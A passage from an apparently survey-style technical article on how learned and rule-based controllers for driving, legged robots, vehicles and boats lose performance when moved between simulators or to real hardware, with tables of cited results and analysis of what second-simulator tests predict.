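| Random | IDM | 55.4 | 52.9 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| Random | PDM-Closed | 63.9 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 67.1 |
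| Random | SMART | 48.1 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| Random | PPO | 58.1 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 64.6 |

Replacing IDM traffic with SMART traffic does not reproduce the result from nuPlan-R. On the interactive scenes, PDM-Closed gains 6.3 points, more than PPO does. On the random scenes, all four planners lose between 1.3 and 2.8 points. The planners' ranking does not change in either set. So learned traffic does not always hurt rule-based planners, even in difficult scenes.

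Replacing IDM traffic with replayed traffic reproduces the pattern. IDM and PDM-Closed lose points on both sets, while SMART, which imitates recorded drivers, gains 10.2 points on the interactive scenes and 1.9 on the random ones. PPO is also learned, but it loses points as the rule-based planners do. This is good evidence that the gains in nuPlan-R depend both on imitating recorded drivers and on traffic that stays close to the recordings.

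PPO trained in PPO traffic, so the PPO column allows a real comparison between L and another simulator. When the traffic changes from PPO to IDM on the interactive scenes, PPO loses 14.4 points, or 24 per cent, and PDM-Closed loses 5.1, or 18 per cent. On the random scenes, PPO loses 6.5 points and PDM-Closed loses 3.2. The learned policy again has the larger drop when its score in L comes from the traffic it trained in. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such policies overfit to their training opponents. PPO still remains well ahead of PDM-Closed on the interactive scenes.

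Harder scenes alone do not reverse the ranking either. The interPlan benchmark modifies nuPlan scenes by hand to make them harder but keeps the IDM traffic. Le Large and colleagues list interPlan scores of 41.23 for PDM-Closed, 36.96 for the learned planner FlowDrive and 24.71 for Diffusion-Planner. Log replay scores only 14.76 because the recorded path no longer suits the modified scene. The Mosaic planner, which at each step chooses the better proposal from PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive that includes some rules, scores 54.10. Rules and learning evidently fail in different scenes, so a single ranking of the two approaches leaves out useful information.

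Learned planners can also lose their advantage when the roads change. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a version of UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas. In reactive traffic, it scored 57 there and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested Diffusion-Planner in new cities without retraining. In non-reactive traffic, the planner's score fell from 89.87 on nuPlan to between 21.5 and 49.2, depending on the city. nuPlan-R keeps nuPlan's roads, so its results do not include this kind of loss.

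## Walking robots and vehicles moved between physics engines

The driving benchmarks changed the traffic but kept the car's physics fixed. Robotics researchers often keep the task fixed and change the physics engine, the program that computes how bodies move and collide. A learned policy can succeed in every trial in one engine and fail in most trials in another, even when both simulate the same robot.

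### Why two engines disagree about the same robot

A robot model lists masses, lengths and joints, but the engine decides what happens when a foot touches the floor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, contrast two approaches. PhysX, the engine in Isaac Gym, corrects contacts with rigid impulses, while MuJoCo softens the contact rules so that bodies can slide slightly. According to Lu and Chen (2026), in *VMimic*, MuJoCo looks for accelerations that stay close to contact-free motion but also come close to obeying the contact rules. For one foot pushed sideways, a simplified version minimises

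$$\tfrac{1}{2}m(a-a_0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}D(a-r)^2$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $a_0$ is the acceleration without friction, $r$ is the acceleration that friction calls for, and $D$ sets how strongly the engine enforces it. If friction opposes sliding at speed $v$ with $r = -bv$, the foot settles at

$$v = \frac{m\,a_0}{D\,b}$$

The foot therefore creeps under a steady push, even where real friction would hold it still. Multiplying $D$ by 100 divides the creep speed by 100.

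Joint inertia and the time step can also cause disagreement between engines. A motor's spinning rotor adds to the limb's inertia, or resistance to changes in speed. Suppose the joint's controller brakes with a torque of $d$ times the joint's speed, and the engine holds that torque constant for a step of length $h$. With total inertia $I$, each step multiplies the speed by $1 - dh/I$. If $d$ is 0.5, $h$ is 0.005 seconds and $I$ is 0.001 kg m², the factor is −1.5, so the joint reverses direction and speeds up by 50 per cent at every step. Adding a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg m² changes the factor to 0.58, and the joint slows down smoothly. An engine that calculates the torque from the speed at the end of the step avoids the problem even without rotor inertia.

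Collision shapes also differ, because engines replace the robot's exact surface with simple shapes. Lu and Chen's model of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot has 502 pairs of shapes to check for contact. One version of the G1 in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, has only three collision boxes.

Lu and Chen also measured the prediction error over one control step of 20 milliseconds, using a high-precision run of MuJoCo as the reference. MuJoCo Warp, which solves the same equations on a graphics processor, differed from the reference velocities by about one part in a million at the median. Genesis, a separate engine, differed by 5.5 per cent. Even among states without abrupt contact changes, the worst one per cent of Genesis's predictions differed by 48 per cent or more. These figures are differences from MuJoCo, which may itself simulate a real robot inaccurately.

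### Why MuJoCo is usually the second engine

Researchers trained policies in Isaac Gym because it could simulate thousands of robots on a GPU, while MuJoCo at the time ran only on CPUs. They then used MuJoCo to check the trained policies. The check can also cover the robot's control software. Liu and colleagues made MuJoCo imitate their robot's hardware interface, so the same program runs in simulation and on the robot.

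Speed is no longer a good reason for this division of labour. In Lu and Chen's timings, one control step for 4,096 G1 robots takes 6.2 milliseconds in MuJoCo Warp and 27.5 in Isaac Lab with PhysX and three boxes, on the same graphics processor. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran MuJoCo on an ordinary processor and used the graphics processor only for learning. With the same learning algorithm, one task took about 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 120 for a system that ran everything on the graphics processor. Researchers who train in MuJoCo need a different engine for the second test.

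Researchers disagree about whether MuJoCo is the higher-fidelity simulator. *SKooP* rates MuJoCo's physics above Isaac Gym's, but *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats all engines as different approximations of reality and does not rank them.

### Four engines in a train-by-test matrix

Lei and colleagues trained G1 policies to imitate 14 reference motions and tested each policy in four engines. A trial fails if the average position error over the robot's body ever exceeds half a metre. The team's software gives each engine the same friction, motor, mass and time-step settings as far as possible. These are the success rates:

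| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

The policy trained in Isaac Gym loses 67.9 percentage points when tested in Isaac Sim, and the one trained in Genesis loses 95.7 when tested in Isaac Gym. The matrix also includes policies trained in each of these engines, so we can separate the effect of a harder test engine from dependence on the training engine, L. Policies trained in Genesis and Isaac Gym both succeed every time in the engines they were trained in, so none of the 95.7-point loss comes from a lower attainable score. For the move from Isaac Gym to Isaac Sim, a lower attainable score accounts for 4.3 points and training in a different engine accounts for the other 63.6.

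A larger drop in performance does not mean that the new engine is more faithful. Of the three training engines, Isaac Gym is the hardest for policies trained in other engines, even though it gives up some accuracy for speed. Those policies succeed in only 9 per cent of trials on average in Isaac Gym, compared with 52 per cent in Isaac Sim.

Sharing a physics engine also does not reliably predict how well policies transfer between two simulators. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use versions of PhysX, but policies transfer poorly between them in both directions. Policies transfer much better between Isaac Sim and Genesis, which use different solvers. A difference between PhysX versions or a setting that the matching software missed could explain this, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

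The position errors are harder to interpret than the success rates. The policy trained in Isaac Gym fails 77 per cent of its trials in Genesis, yet its average error is lower there (105 millimetres) than in Isaac Gym (140 millimetres), presumably because failed trials end before their largest errors can be included.

### Training in several engines at once

Lei and colleagues also trained single policies in several engines in parallel. The policy trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeds in 92.9 per cent of trials in Isaac Gym and 100 per cent in Isaac Sim, so it largely avoids the drop in success that occurs when a policy trained in one of those two engines is run in the other.

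The gain is less certain in an engine outside the training mix. In MuJoCo, this policy succeeds in 56.4 per cent of trials. The paper highlights an improvement of 52.8 per cent, but this is the percentage-point gap to the Isaac Sim policy, the worst of the three single-engine policies. The improvement over the Isaac Gym policy is 6.4 points, less than the 7.1 or so points that one motion out of 14 can contribute to the success rate.

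Adding a training engine does not always help. A policy trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeds in 40 per cent of trials in Isaac Gym, far more than a policy trained in either engine alone, but in MuJoCo it succeeds in 10 per cent, slightly less than the policy trained only in Genesis. For one motion, training in three engines raised success in MuJoCo from 10 to 100 per cent, while domain randomization within a single engine left it at 10.

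The engines need to run in parallel during training. When the team trained in one engine after another, success in Isaac Gym was 10.7 per cent lower with three engines than with two. They attribute the drop to the policy forgetting what it had learned earlier. Parallel training added little time, with one update taking 5.0 seconds with all three engines and 4.7 seconds with Genesis alone.

Lei and colleagues support the method with a theorem that a mixture of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality, in worst-case Wasserstein distance, than the best single engine. Averaging engines does not guarantee this. If one engine puts the foot a centimetre short and another puts it a centimetre too far, an equal mixture is still a centimetre off in Wasserstein distance. When the real dynamics are deterministic, a mixture reduces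 the worst error only if the engines make their worst errors in different states. The theorem also describes a simulator that picks an engine at random at every step, whereas each robot in the experiment stays in one engine.

### A setting can matter more than the engine

Lu and Chen trained G1 robot policies in their own simulator, NablaEngine, to follow 40 clips of human motion totaling about two and a half hours. On a scale where perfect tracking scores 1, the final policies average 0.930 in both NablaEngine and MuJoCo Warp. Both programs solve MuJoCo's equations for the same robot model, so the equal scores are little evidence that the policies are robust to different physics.

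Simulating collisions between the robot's own parts made a much larger difference. InstantTrack, an open-source program for training G1 policies, normally ignores these collisions, so one leg can pass through the other, and its policies score 0.87. When Lu and Chen turned on self-collisions in MuJoCo Warp and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.75, a relative drop of 14 per cent. Different collision shapes accounted for only about 0.02, and cutting solver iterations from 100 to 10 had no measurable effect.

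Self-collisions make the task only slightly harder. The latest version of InstantTrack reaches 0.890 when trained with them and 0.900 without. Most of the 0.12 loss therefore seems to come from movements that the policies learned while the legs could pass through each other.

Rotor inertia had an even larger effect in *SKooP*, which trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs. Isaac Gym set the rotor inertia to zero by default, and the paper reports that this value causes failure in MuJoCo, though it gives no failure rate. The unstable joint described earlier is one possible reason. The robot never failed in MuJoCo with rotor inertias of 0.002 and 0.005 kg m². Successful transfer therefore depended on setting the rotor inertia in MuJoCo to a value that the policy had not trained with.

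Even then, the robot turned less accurately in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. At a friction coefficient of 1, its mean squared error in turning speed rose from 0.17 to 0.50, while its error in linear speed hardly changed. Based on the paper's default settings, this condition appears to have been tested twice, and the second pair of turning errors was 0.23 and 0.50. The rise is therefore larger than the variation between tests.

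### When the second engine gives a better score

The policy that Liu and colleagues tested follows speed commands more accurately in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym, where it trained. It walks a four-legged Unitree B1 robot that carries an arm. The team gave it the same 23-second series of commands in both engines, with the arm held low, in the middle and high. Each cell gives the average error in forward speed (metres per second), then in turning speed (radians per second):

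| Arm position | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo, default friction | MuJoCo, stiffened friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.144 / 0.231 | 0.113 / 0.123 | 0.118 / 0.120 |
| Middle | 0.144 / 0.118 | 0.123 / 0.118 | 0.109 / 0.110 |
| High | 0.163 / 0.114 | 0.123 / 0.122 | 0.112 / 0.118 |

With the arm low, the robot in Isaac Gym kept twisting from side to side, which Liu and colleagues attribute to PhysX's rigid impulses. In MuJoCo the twisting disappeared, but the robot's feet slid while it stood still. The team made friction a hundred times stiffer relative to the upward contact force, which is similar to increasing $D$ in the equation for the creeping foot. The sliding almost stopped, and the speed errors while standing fell to 0.00.

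Liu and colleagues warn that this near-perfect result reflects unrealistic traction. The policy had not changed, so it could not have become more robust. The warning applies mainly to standing, because stiffer friction changed the averages much less and slightly increased the forward error with the arm low. Most of the improvement over Isaac Gym already appeared with default friction. That improvement might mean that Isaac Gym exaggerates the twisting, since the physical robot did not keep oscillating in this way. A negative drop can therefore come from errors in L, from settings in H that make the task easier, or from both.

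### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

A neural network can also serve as the training simulator. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to predict the next state of a two-legged robot from its last 16 states and actions. When all its training data came from a single finished policy, the network predicted that the robot would walk steadily under another policy, but in the reference simulator the robot collapsed immediately.

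The data covered only the narrow range of states the first policy visited, so it contained few examples of how other policies fail. Training a policy inside such a network makes the problem worse, because the policy earns the same reward whether or not the network's prediction of stability is correct.

Varied data helped more than any other change the team describes. They kept the data at 40,000 recorded steps and changed only the number of policies that supplied them. They then trained a policy in each resulting network and tested it in Isaac Sim. The normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. The sources included unfinished versions of the policy, which make mistakes that a finished one avoids.

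The team also discouraged policies from entering states where the network's predictions were uncertain. The network makes several predictions of the next state, and the training reward falls when they disagree. On a slippery floor, this penalty raised the success rate from 77.6 to 93.6 per cent. A penalty ten times stronger reduced it to 60.4 per cent, probably because the policy stayed too close to its existing behaviour.

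The length of each imagined run mattered even more. With two-second runs, the policy succeeded in 93.6 per cent of tests on the slippery floor, but with 20-second runs it succeeded in only 12.6 per cent. In a 20-second run, the network builds on its own predictions 1,000 times, so its errors have much more time to accumulate.

Dai and colleagues also moved policies from Isaac Sim to MuJoCo, but they added a 15-kilogram load or made the floor slippery at the same time. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms succeeded in only 3.3 per cent of the heavy-load tests. The test load was five times the heaviest load in training, so this result does not isolate the effect of changing engines.

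### A racing car trained on a learned model

Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, applied the same idea to vehicles. BeamNG, a detailed driving simulator, ran only about two training steps a second in their setup, and policies trained directly in it did not converge. The team recorded eight hours of human driving in BeamNG, fitted models of the car's motion to the recordings, and put those models into GPUDrive, a fast traffic simulator, where training ran at about 6,000 steps a second. They then tested the policies in BeamNG on following a racing line around a 2.8-kilometre track.

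The team compared a simple model without tyre slip, a model with tyre physics, and a transformer, a neural network with no built-in physics. All the resulting policies completed the dry track. With full speed and rotation readings, they stayed about 9 centimetres from the racing line on average. The steering column gives the average change between consecutive commands, multiplied by 100, on a scale from −1 to 1:

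| Model used in training | Prediction error after one second | Steering change in BeamNG |
|---|---|---|
| No tyre slip | 0.54 m | 1.79 |
| Tyre physics | 0.33 m | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 3.37 |

The transformer was the most accurate model, but the policy trained in it steered the most roughly. Gu and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the policy may have exploited subtle errors in the transformer. The prediction errors were measured on states from human driving, and the trained policy may visit others. Comparing the transformer with BeamNG on the policy's own drives would test the explanation directly.

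Seven patches of ice caused much larger failures. A policy trained on the tyre-physics model with dry roads covered 30 per cent of the track before it lost control. Adding a learned correction raised this to 40 per cent, and training on ice as well raised it to 83 per cent. With the transformer model, training on ice also raised the distance, from 19 to 59 per cent. The results varied widely over ten runs.

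Giving the policy a label for when the car was on ice made it perform worse. With the corrected tyre model, the distance covered fell from 83 to 29 per cent. Gu and colleagues think the policy learned to rely on how the tyre model responded to the label, which did not match BeamNG. Without the label, the policy had to respond to the car's measured sideways speed and rotation.

The experiment does not measure the drop from L to H, because the team scored the policies on ordinary traffic scenes in GPUDrive but on a racetrack in BeamNG. The team also ran no rule-based or model predictive controller on the track, and none of the transfer tests with legged robots included one, so the excess drop is unknown for all of these experiments. In PolySim's matrix, for instance, the policies trained in each engine show that the task is achievable there, but they do not show whether a hand-designed walking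 controller would lose more or less than 68 points between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim.

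## Whether a loss in a second simulator predicts a loss in the real world

Tests in a second simulator are useful to engineers mainly if they predict performance on real hardware. A policy that keeps its score in H should also keep it on the real system, and competing policies should rank in the same order in both. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* explicitly treats the drop between two simulators with different noise settings as an indicator of how reliably a controller will work on real robots. *SimEX* (2026) uses a second simulator in place of a physical robot to compare adaptation methods, because repeating every run on hardware would be impractical.

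The prediction is sound only if H includes the real effects that would make the policy fail and does not share L's errors about them. It also assumes that a policy that copes with the change from L to H will cope with the change from H to reality, though the two changes may be quite different. H is worth using only if it predicts real scores better than L does. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) examines this last requirement using 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had tested on real robots.

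### Twenty policies on a model road

Buitenweg (2025), in *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, made the same comparison for small driving robots. He trained 20 policies in CARLA, a detailed city driving simulator, to steer from camera images at a constant speed. He then ran them in Gym-Duckietown and on a Duckiebot, a wheeled robot that drove on a model road. Gym-Duckietown is less detailed than CARLA, but its road layout closely matches that of the model road.

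The CARLA scores were almost useless for predicting real performance. Seventeen of the 20 policies completed every lap in CARLA, while their success on the real road ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. Gym-Duckietown did much better:

| Camera image | Policies | Correlation, Gym-Duckietown and reality | Average difference from reality, Gym-Duckietown | Average difference from reality, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
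| Colour | 8 | 0.80 | 10.6 points | 66.3 points |
| Greyscale | 8 | 0.41 | 14.9 points | 75.8 points |
| Segmented into road, markings and background | 4 | 0.89 | 1.5 points | 47.5 points |

The highest correlation comes from only four policies and is the weakest evidence. Three of them each completed five of ten real laps and the fourth completed six, so the correlation depends on a single lap. Across all 20 policies, the published results give a correlation of about 0.76.

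Even with a correlation of that size, the policy that scores best in the simulator can do worse than others in the real world. The greyscale policy with the best score in Gym-Duckietown, 51 per cent, completed one real lap in ten, while two policies that scored 23 and 25 per cent completed five in ten. Buitenweg concludes that the intermediate simulator cannot replace real tests.

He also trained a colour policy in Gym-Duckietown for comparison. It completed all ten real laps but none in CARLA. An engineer who had used CARLA as the demanding second test would have rejected the best policy in the experiment. Gym-Duckietown was the better predictor, probably because it resembled this particular road more closely, and CARLA's greater detail did not make up for that difference.

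### A forestry vehicle that passed with noise and delays

An easy way to make a second simulator is to add noise and delays to the first. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) found a case where this wrongly predicted real-world performance. They trained policies to drive a full-size, six-wheeled forestry vehicle with hydraulic motors and suspension, and tested four of them on the real vehicle.

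One of the four policies had trained under ideal conditions, with no penalty for abrupt commands. It scored best in simulation, even after the team added sensor noise and realistic delays, but its score fell sharply on the real vehicle. Its commands jumped between extremes, and the team could hear the hydraulic motors struggling to build up and release pressure. The policies that had trained with delays and a penalty for abrupt commands performed nearly as well in reality as in simulation.

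Every version of the simulator, including those with added noise and delays, represented the hydraulics with simplified motors. Abrupt commands probably exposed this simplification. The evidence is thin because a positioning fault ruined the data from two of this policy's three test drives, but this is the kind of failure that a modified copy of L is least likely to reveal.

### Robots that trained without leg physics

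If results from a second simulator can be misleading, one alternative is to train in the most realistic simulator available. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Rethinking Sim2Real* with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot had to walk through a furnished lobby to a goal, using a depth camera and no map.

The policy chooses a walking speed and turning rate once a second. In simple training, the simulator moves the robot directly to the position those speeds imply, as long as nothing is in the way. In detailed training, a leg controller converts the speeds into joint torques 240 times a second, and a physics engine calculates the contact between the feet and the floor. On the real robot, Boston Dynamics' own controller moves the legs, whichever way the policy was trained.

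| Training simulator | Leg physics | Success in the simulated lobby | Success in the real lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | No | 93.3% | 100% |
| Habitat | Yes | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| iGibson | Yes | 20.0% | 67.7% |

Each row covers 15 real runs, from three trained policies on five routes. No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 67.7 per cent, so that figure is probably a misprint for 66.7, or ten successes. Comparing it with 100 per cent also means comparing policies from two different simulators. Among the Habitat policies, those trained without leg physics succeeded in all 15 runs, and those trained with it succeeded in six.

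Truong and colleagues say policies trained in a simple simulator can perform better partly because it runs faster, which gives a policy far more practice in the same time. In a separate simulated test with a smaller robot, they trained policies without leg physics for three days and policies with it for seven. The policies trained without leg physics still got about 500 million steps of experience, compared with 50 million for the others, and succeeded 12 percentage points more often even when the test included leg physics.

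Their other reason is that policies learn to depend on inaccurate leg physics. For the smaller robot, a policy trained with Habitat's leg physics succeeded in 49.8 per cent of episodes there but only 22.3 per cent in iGibson. Policies trained with leg physics in iGibson reached only 24.2 per cent, which weakens the drop as evidence. Separating the effect of simulator speed from the effect of inaccurate physics would require giving the policies equal amounts of practice.

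The simple simulator also had an advantage specific to this robot. Boston Dynamics does not publish its leg controller, so the detailed simulation had to use a different one. The simple simulator left out the legs, so the policy did not learn how the wrong controller behaves. This approach works only if the real robot has a controller that reliably follows speed commands. Truong and colleagues agree that tasks such as handling objects with fingers or learning to walk need detailed physics.

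Adding some realism to the simple simulator did help. The team measured how Spot's actual movements differed from its commands and added random errors of the same size. The policies still succeeded every time, and their score for taking short paths rose from about 83 to as much as 89 out of 100. The earlier office experiment in Switzerland fits this pattern because its policy also came from a simple model fitted to measurements from the real system.

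The results partly support the sim-to-sim prediction. Policies trained without leg physics did well in both simulators and in reality, so the simulators correctly predicted the largest difference. But the simulated lobby ranked the two groups trained with leg physics in the wrong order.

### When realism makes learning harder

Morgenstein and Masetty describe another cost of realistic training, which grows with the size of the robot. Early in training, a policy explores by choosing random target angles for the joints. A controller multiplies the difference between the target and actual angle by a stiffness $K$ to get the torque. To hold the robot up against gravity, $K$ must grow in proportion to mass times length. If a robot is $c$ times larger in every dimension, its mass grows with $c^3$, and so does the greatest torque its motors can produce, $\tau_{max}$:

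$$K \propto c^3 \times c = c^4, \qquad \frac{K}{\tau_{max}} \propto \frac{c^4}{c^3} = c$$

In a robot twice as large, the same random error in angle takes up twice the share of the available torque. The motors soon reach their limits, and the policy learns little from its attempts. Lower stiffness makes exploration easier, but then the simulated joints no longer behave like the real ones.

Their solution for Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, is to first train a policy in a simplified version of Isaac Lab with low stiffness and no delays, joint friction or torque limits. During this training, a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then learns to reproduce those poses in a MuJoCo model that the team has checked against the hardware, and this new policy runs on the robot.

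The case study reports no success rates and no comparison with training in MuJoCo alone, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. It also uses MuJoCo, the second simulator, to train the final policy, so success there is no longer an independent check. The approach still depends on one carefully calibrated simulator, although researchers can experiment more freely before they use it.

### A waste-collecting boat in 420 matched runs

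In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a policy in Isaac Lab to steer a small twin-hulled boat over floating waste. They then tested it in Gazebo, which implements the physics separately, and on a real boat. Both tests used the same 15 target positions under the same 14 conditions, giving 210 simulated and 210 field runs. A run succeeded if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach.

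The boat succeeded in 204 runs in Gazebo and 199 in the field. These are some of the conditions, with thruster effort per metre of distance to the target:

| Condition | Success, Gazebo | Success, field | Effort, Gazebo | Effort, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Large errors in the target's position | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Uneven load | 100% | 100% | 35.6 | 41.0 |
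| Right thruster at half strength | 100% | 93% | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Policy trained without the thruster limit | 93% | 73% | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| The same policy, with a 0.1-second position delay | 67% | 60% | 60.4 | 64.0 |

A limit on the thrusters caused most of the failures. A chip on the boat restricts how fast the thrust can change, so going from full ahead to full reverse takes up to two seconds. A policy trained without this limit turned too late and swung from side to side. The problem showed up in Gazebo because the team had already measured the limit on the real boat and copied it into the simulator. If they had left it out of Gazebo too, the faulty policy would probably have passed.

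The experiment is a better test of predicting scores than of ranking policies, because it includes only two policies and one of them accounted for 12 of the 14 conditions. The published gaps are also differences between averages, so a run that went better in the field can cancel one that went worse. Even so, Gazebo predicted success closely in most conditions and was least accurate about effort when the boat carried a load.

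These matched runs used calculated target positions instead of the boat's camera. In separate field trials with the real camera, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles on its own. Wind had pushed the other five outside the search area, and the team steered the boat to them by remote control.

### A game-playing agent that failed at the camera

Zhou and colleagues trained a Breakout agent in simulation, and it kept about 0.2 per cent of its score on the physical setup. They also tested an intermediate version that replaced only the game's own picture with a camera image. The game still waited for each action, as in simulation, and the agent needed no keyboard. The agent's score fell from 11.61 to 0.01, so the camera image alone was enough to cause the loss.

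The camera image was slightly darker, blurred and distorted, but people could still play from it. Training through the camera helped only as long as the image did not shift. An agent trained this way scored 0.65, but its score fell to 0.02 when the team shifted the cropped image by five pixels.

The boat's policy depends far less on such details. It receives eight numbers, including its speed and the distance and direction to the target, which mean the same in simulation and on the water. The Breakout agent receives raw pixels, and the camera changes many of them at once. Errors in the boat's input also shrink as it approaches a bottle. The bottle's estimated position is off by about a metre from six metres away but by less than ten centimetres within two metres, so the boat can correct its course, whereas the Breakout agent cannot recover a ball that has gone past.

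Training also differed. Batista and colleagues measured the boat's thrusters and varied their strength, the sensor noise and the external forces during training. Zhou and colleagues used a standard algorithm and describe no comparable variation in the picture. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

But each experiment also contains a test with a single change. The boat performed much worse when training omitted the thruster limit, but large errors in the target position barely affected it. Shifting the picture by five pixels ruined the game agent's performance. Severe losses seem to occur when something the policy depends on was fixed in training but differs in reality. Engineers could have looked for the game agent's weakness without hardware by shifting the simulated picture a few pixels. A failure in H is a useful warning when the change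 that causes it also occurs in reality. The best Duckiebot policy's poor result in CARLA was a false alarm because the real robot never had to drive in a city like CARLA's.

### How well simulators rank policies

Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient in 2019. They tested nine navigation models on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulated 3D scan of the same room. Their first result, with the simulator settings from that year's research competition, was a correlation of 0.18 for success and 0.60 for a score that also rewards short paths. Nine of the 36 pairs of models were in the wrong order in simulation.

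The main cause was a fault in how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped, so the models learned to take shortcuts in simulation by running into obstacles. After the team changed a few settings, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.88, and the number of misordered pairs fell to five. They chose these settings to maximise the correlation, so it could be lower for models they had not tested.

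*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even larger effect of matching the simulator to the real task. Scores on a general collection of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so models that did better in simulation tended to do worse on robots. Scores in simulations built to match the real experiments had a correlation of 0.895 with real performance.

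Recent papers report even closer agreement between simulated and real performance. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model instead of a physics engine and correctly ranked eight versions of a robot policy. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.969 over 22 combinations of robot and task, with an average error of about four percentage points.

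A high correlation across tasks may simply mean that the same tasks are hard in the simulator and in reality. *Genie Sim Benchmark* uses a different model for each task, so its result does not show whether the simulator can be used to choose between two models for the same task. *H2RBench* (2026) also pools tasks, calculating its correlations across 16 combinations of method and task. But it calculates mean maximum rank violation, a measure Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, separately for each task, so that figure does compare methods on the same task.

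Many of these policies also never trained in a simulator. The models in *Genie Sim Benchmark* and the 2023 experiment learned from data recorded on real robots, so they could not have learned tricks like sliding along walls. Their high correlations are therefore weak evidence about policies trained in L, which can depend on errors that H may share.

Good real-world checks are scarce because they require a faithful physical copy of each simulated scene. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that builds simulated scenes from videos, describes this comparison as very difficult to do accurately and reports it for only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and the real world, and one failed in both. These results are encouraging but far too few to estimate a correlation.

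### Training, predicting scores and ranking

A simulator can be good for training but predict real scores poorly. Habitat without leg physics produced policies that always reached their goals in the real lobby. When the training included measured movement errors, the same policies succeeded in only 80 per cent of simulated runs. An engineer who required 90 per cent in simulation would have rejected them. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that even if a simulator produces policies that work well on average, a low correlation between simulated and real scores makes it unreliable for deciding which design change to keep.

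A simulator that ranks policies correctly can still overstate all their success rates, which makes it no help in deciding whether the best one is safe enough to use. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot in generated video, therefore reports the mean bias error alongside its ranking measures:

$$MBE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i - R_i)$$

$S_i$ is the success rate of policy $i$ in simulation, and $R_i$ is its real success rate. The bias is the average of $S_i - R_i$, so if every simulated rate is 20 percentage points too high, the bias is 20 points. A simulator with zero bias may still rank policies in the wrong order, for example if it overstates one policy's success rate by 20 points and understates another's by 20.

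Engineers can correct a consistent bias with a few real trials. *Physical AI* describes a method that runs some trials both in simulation and on the robot, estimates the bias from those pairs, and uses it to adjust a much larger number of simulated trials. This gives a valid confidence interval for the real success rate, which simulation alone cannot provide. But the method reduces the number of real trials by only 20 to 25 per cent, so an estimate that would normally take 100 still takes 75 to 80.

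## Why learned and rule-based controllers lose different amounts

Learned controllers lost more than their baselines in most of the experiments so far, but there are clear exceptions. The table gives the excess relative drop, which is the learned controller's relative drop minus the baseline's. A negative figure means the learned controller lost less than the baseline, or gained while the baseline lost.

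| Transfer | Learned controller | Baseline | Excess relative drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, hourly to 15-minute steps | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Seasonal rule | About +8.5 |
| Ramps, fast model to SUMO | End-to-end reinforcement learning | Feedback rule | +5.8 |
| Ramps, fast model to SUMO | Qwen3-8B after task training | Feedback rule | −0.5 |
| Power plant, fast model to OpenDSS | Hierarchical reinforcement learning | MPC | +2.3 |
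| Driving, interactive scenes, from PPO-controlled cars (PPO's training traffic) to IDM cars | PPO | PDM-Closed | +6.7 |
| Driving, hard scenes, IDM to learned traffic | Diffusion-Planner | PDM-Closed | −20.4 |

The sizes of the percentage changes can't be compared between tasks, because each percentage depends on how the task's score is built. The direction of the change is more informative, and it differs even between two learned controllers on the same ramps, so learning alone can't explain the pattern. Five more specific causes could, and more than one may contribute in the same experiment.

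### Selecting the highest score in L

Suppose training considers many candidate policies. The score of candidate $i$ in L is

$$J_L(\pi_i) = J_H(\pi_i) + c + e_i$$

where $c$ is the amount by which L is easier for every candidate, and $e_i$ is the rest of L's error for this one. The errors $e_i$ average zero over the candidates. A candidate can score highly in L because it is good or because its error is large, so the candidate with the highest score tends to have a positive error. Its drop is $c + e_i$, which is then larger than the average drop. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens in decisions generally: the option that looks best is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

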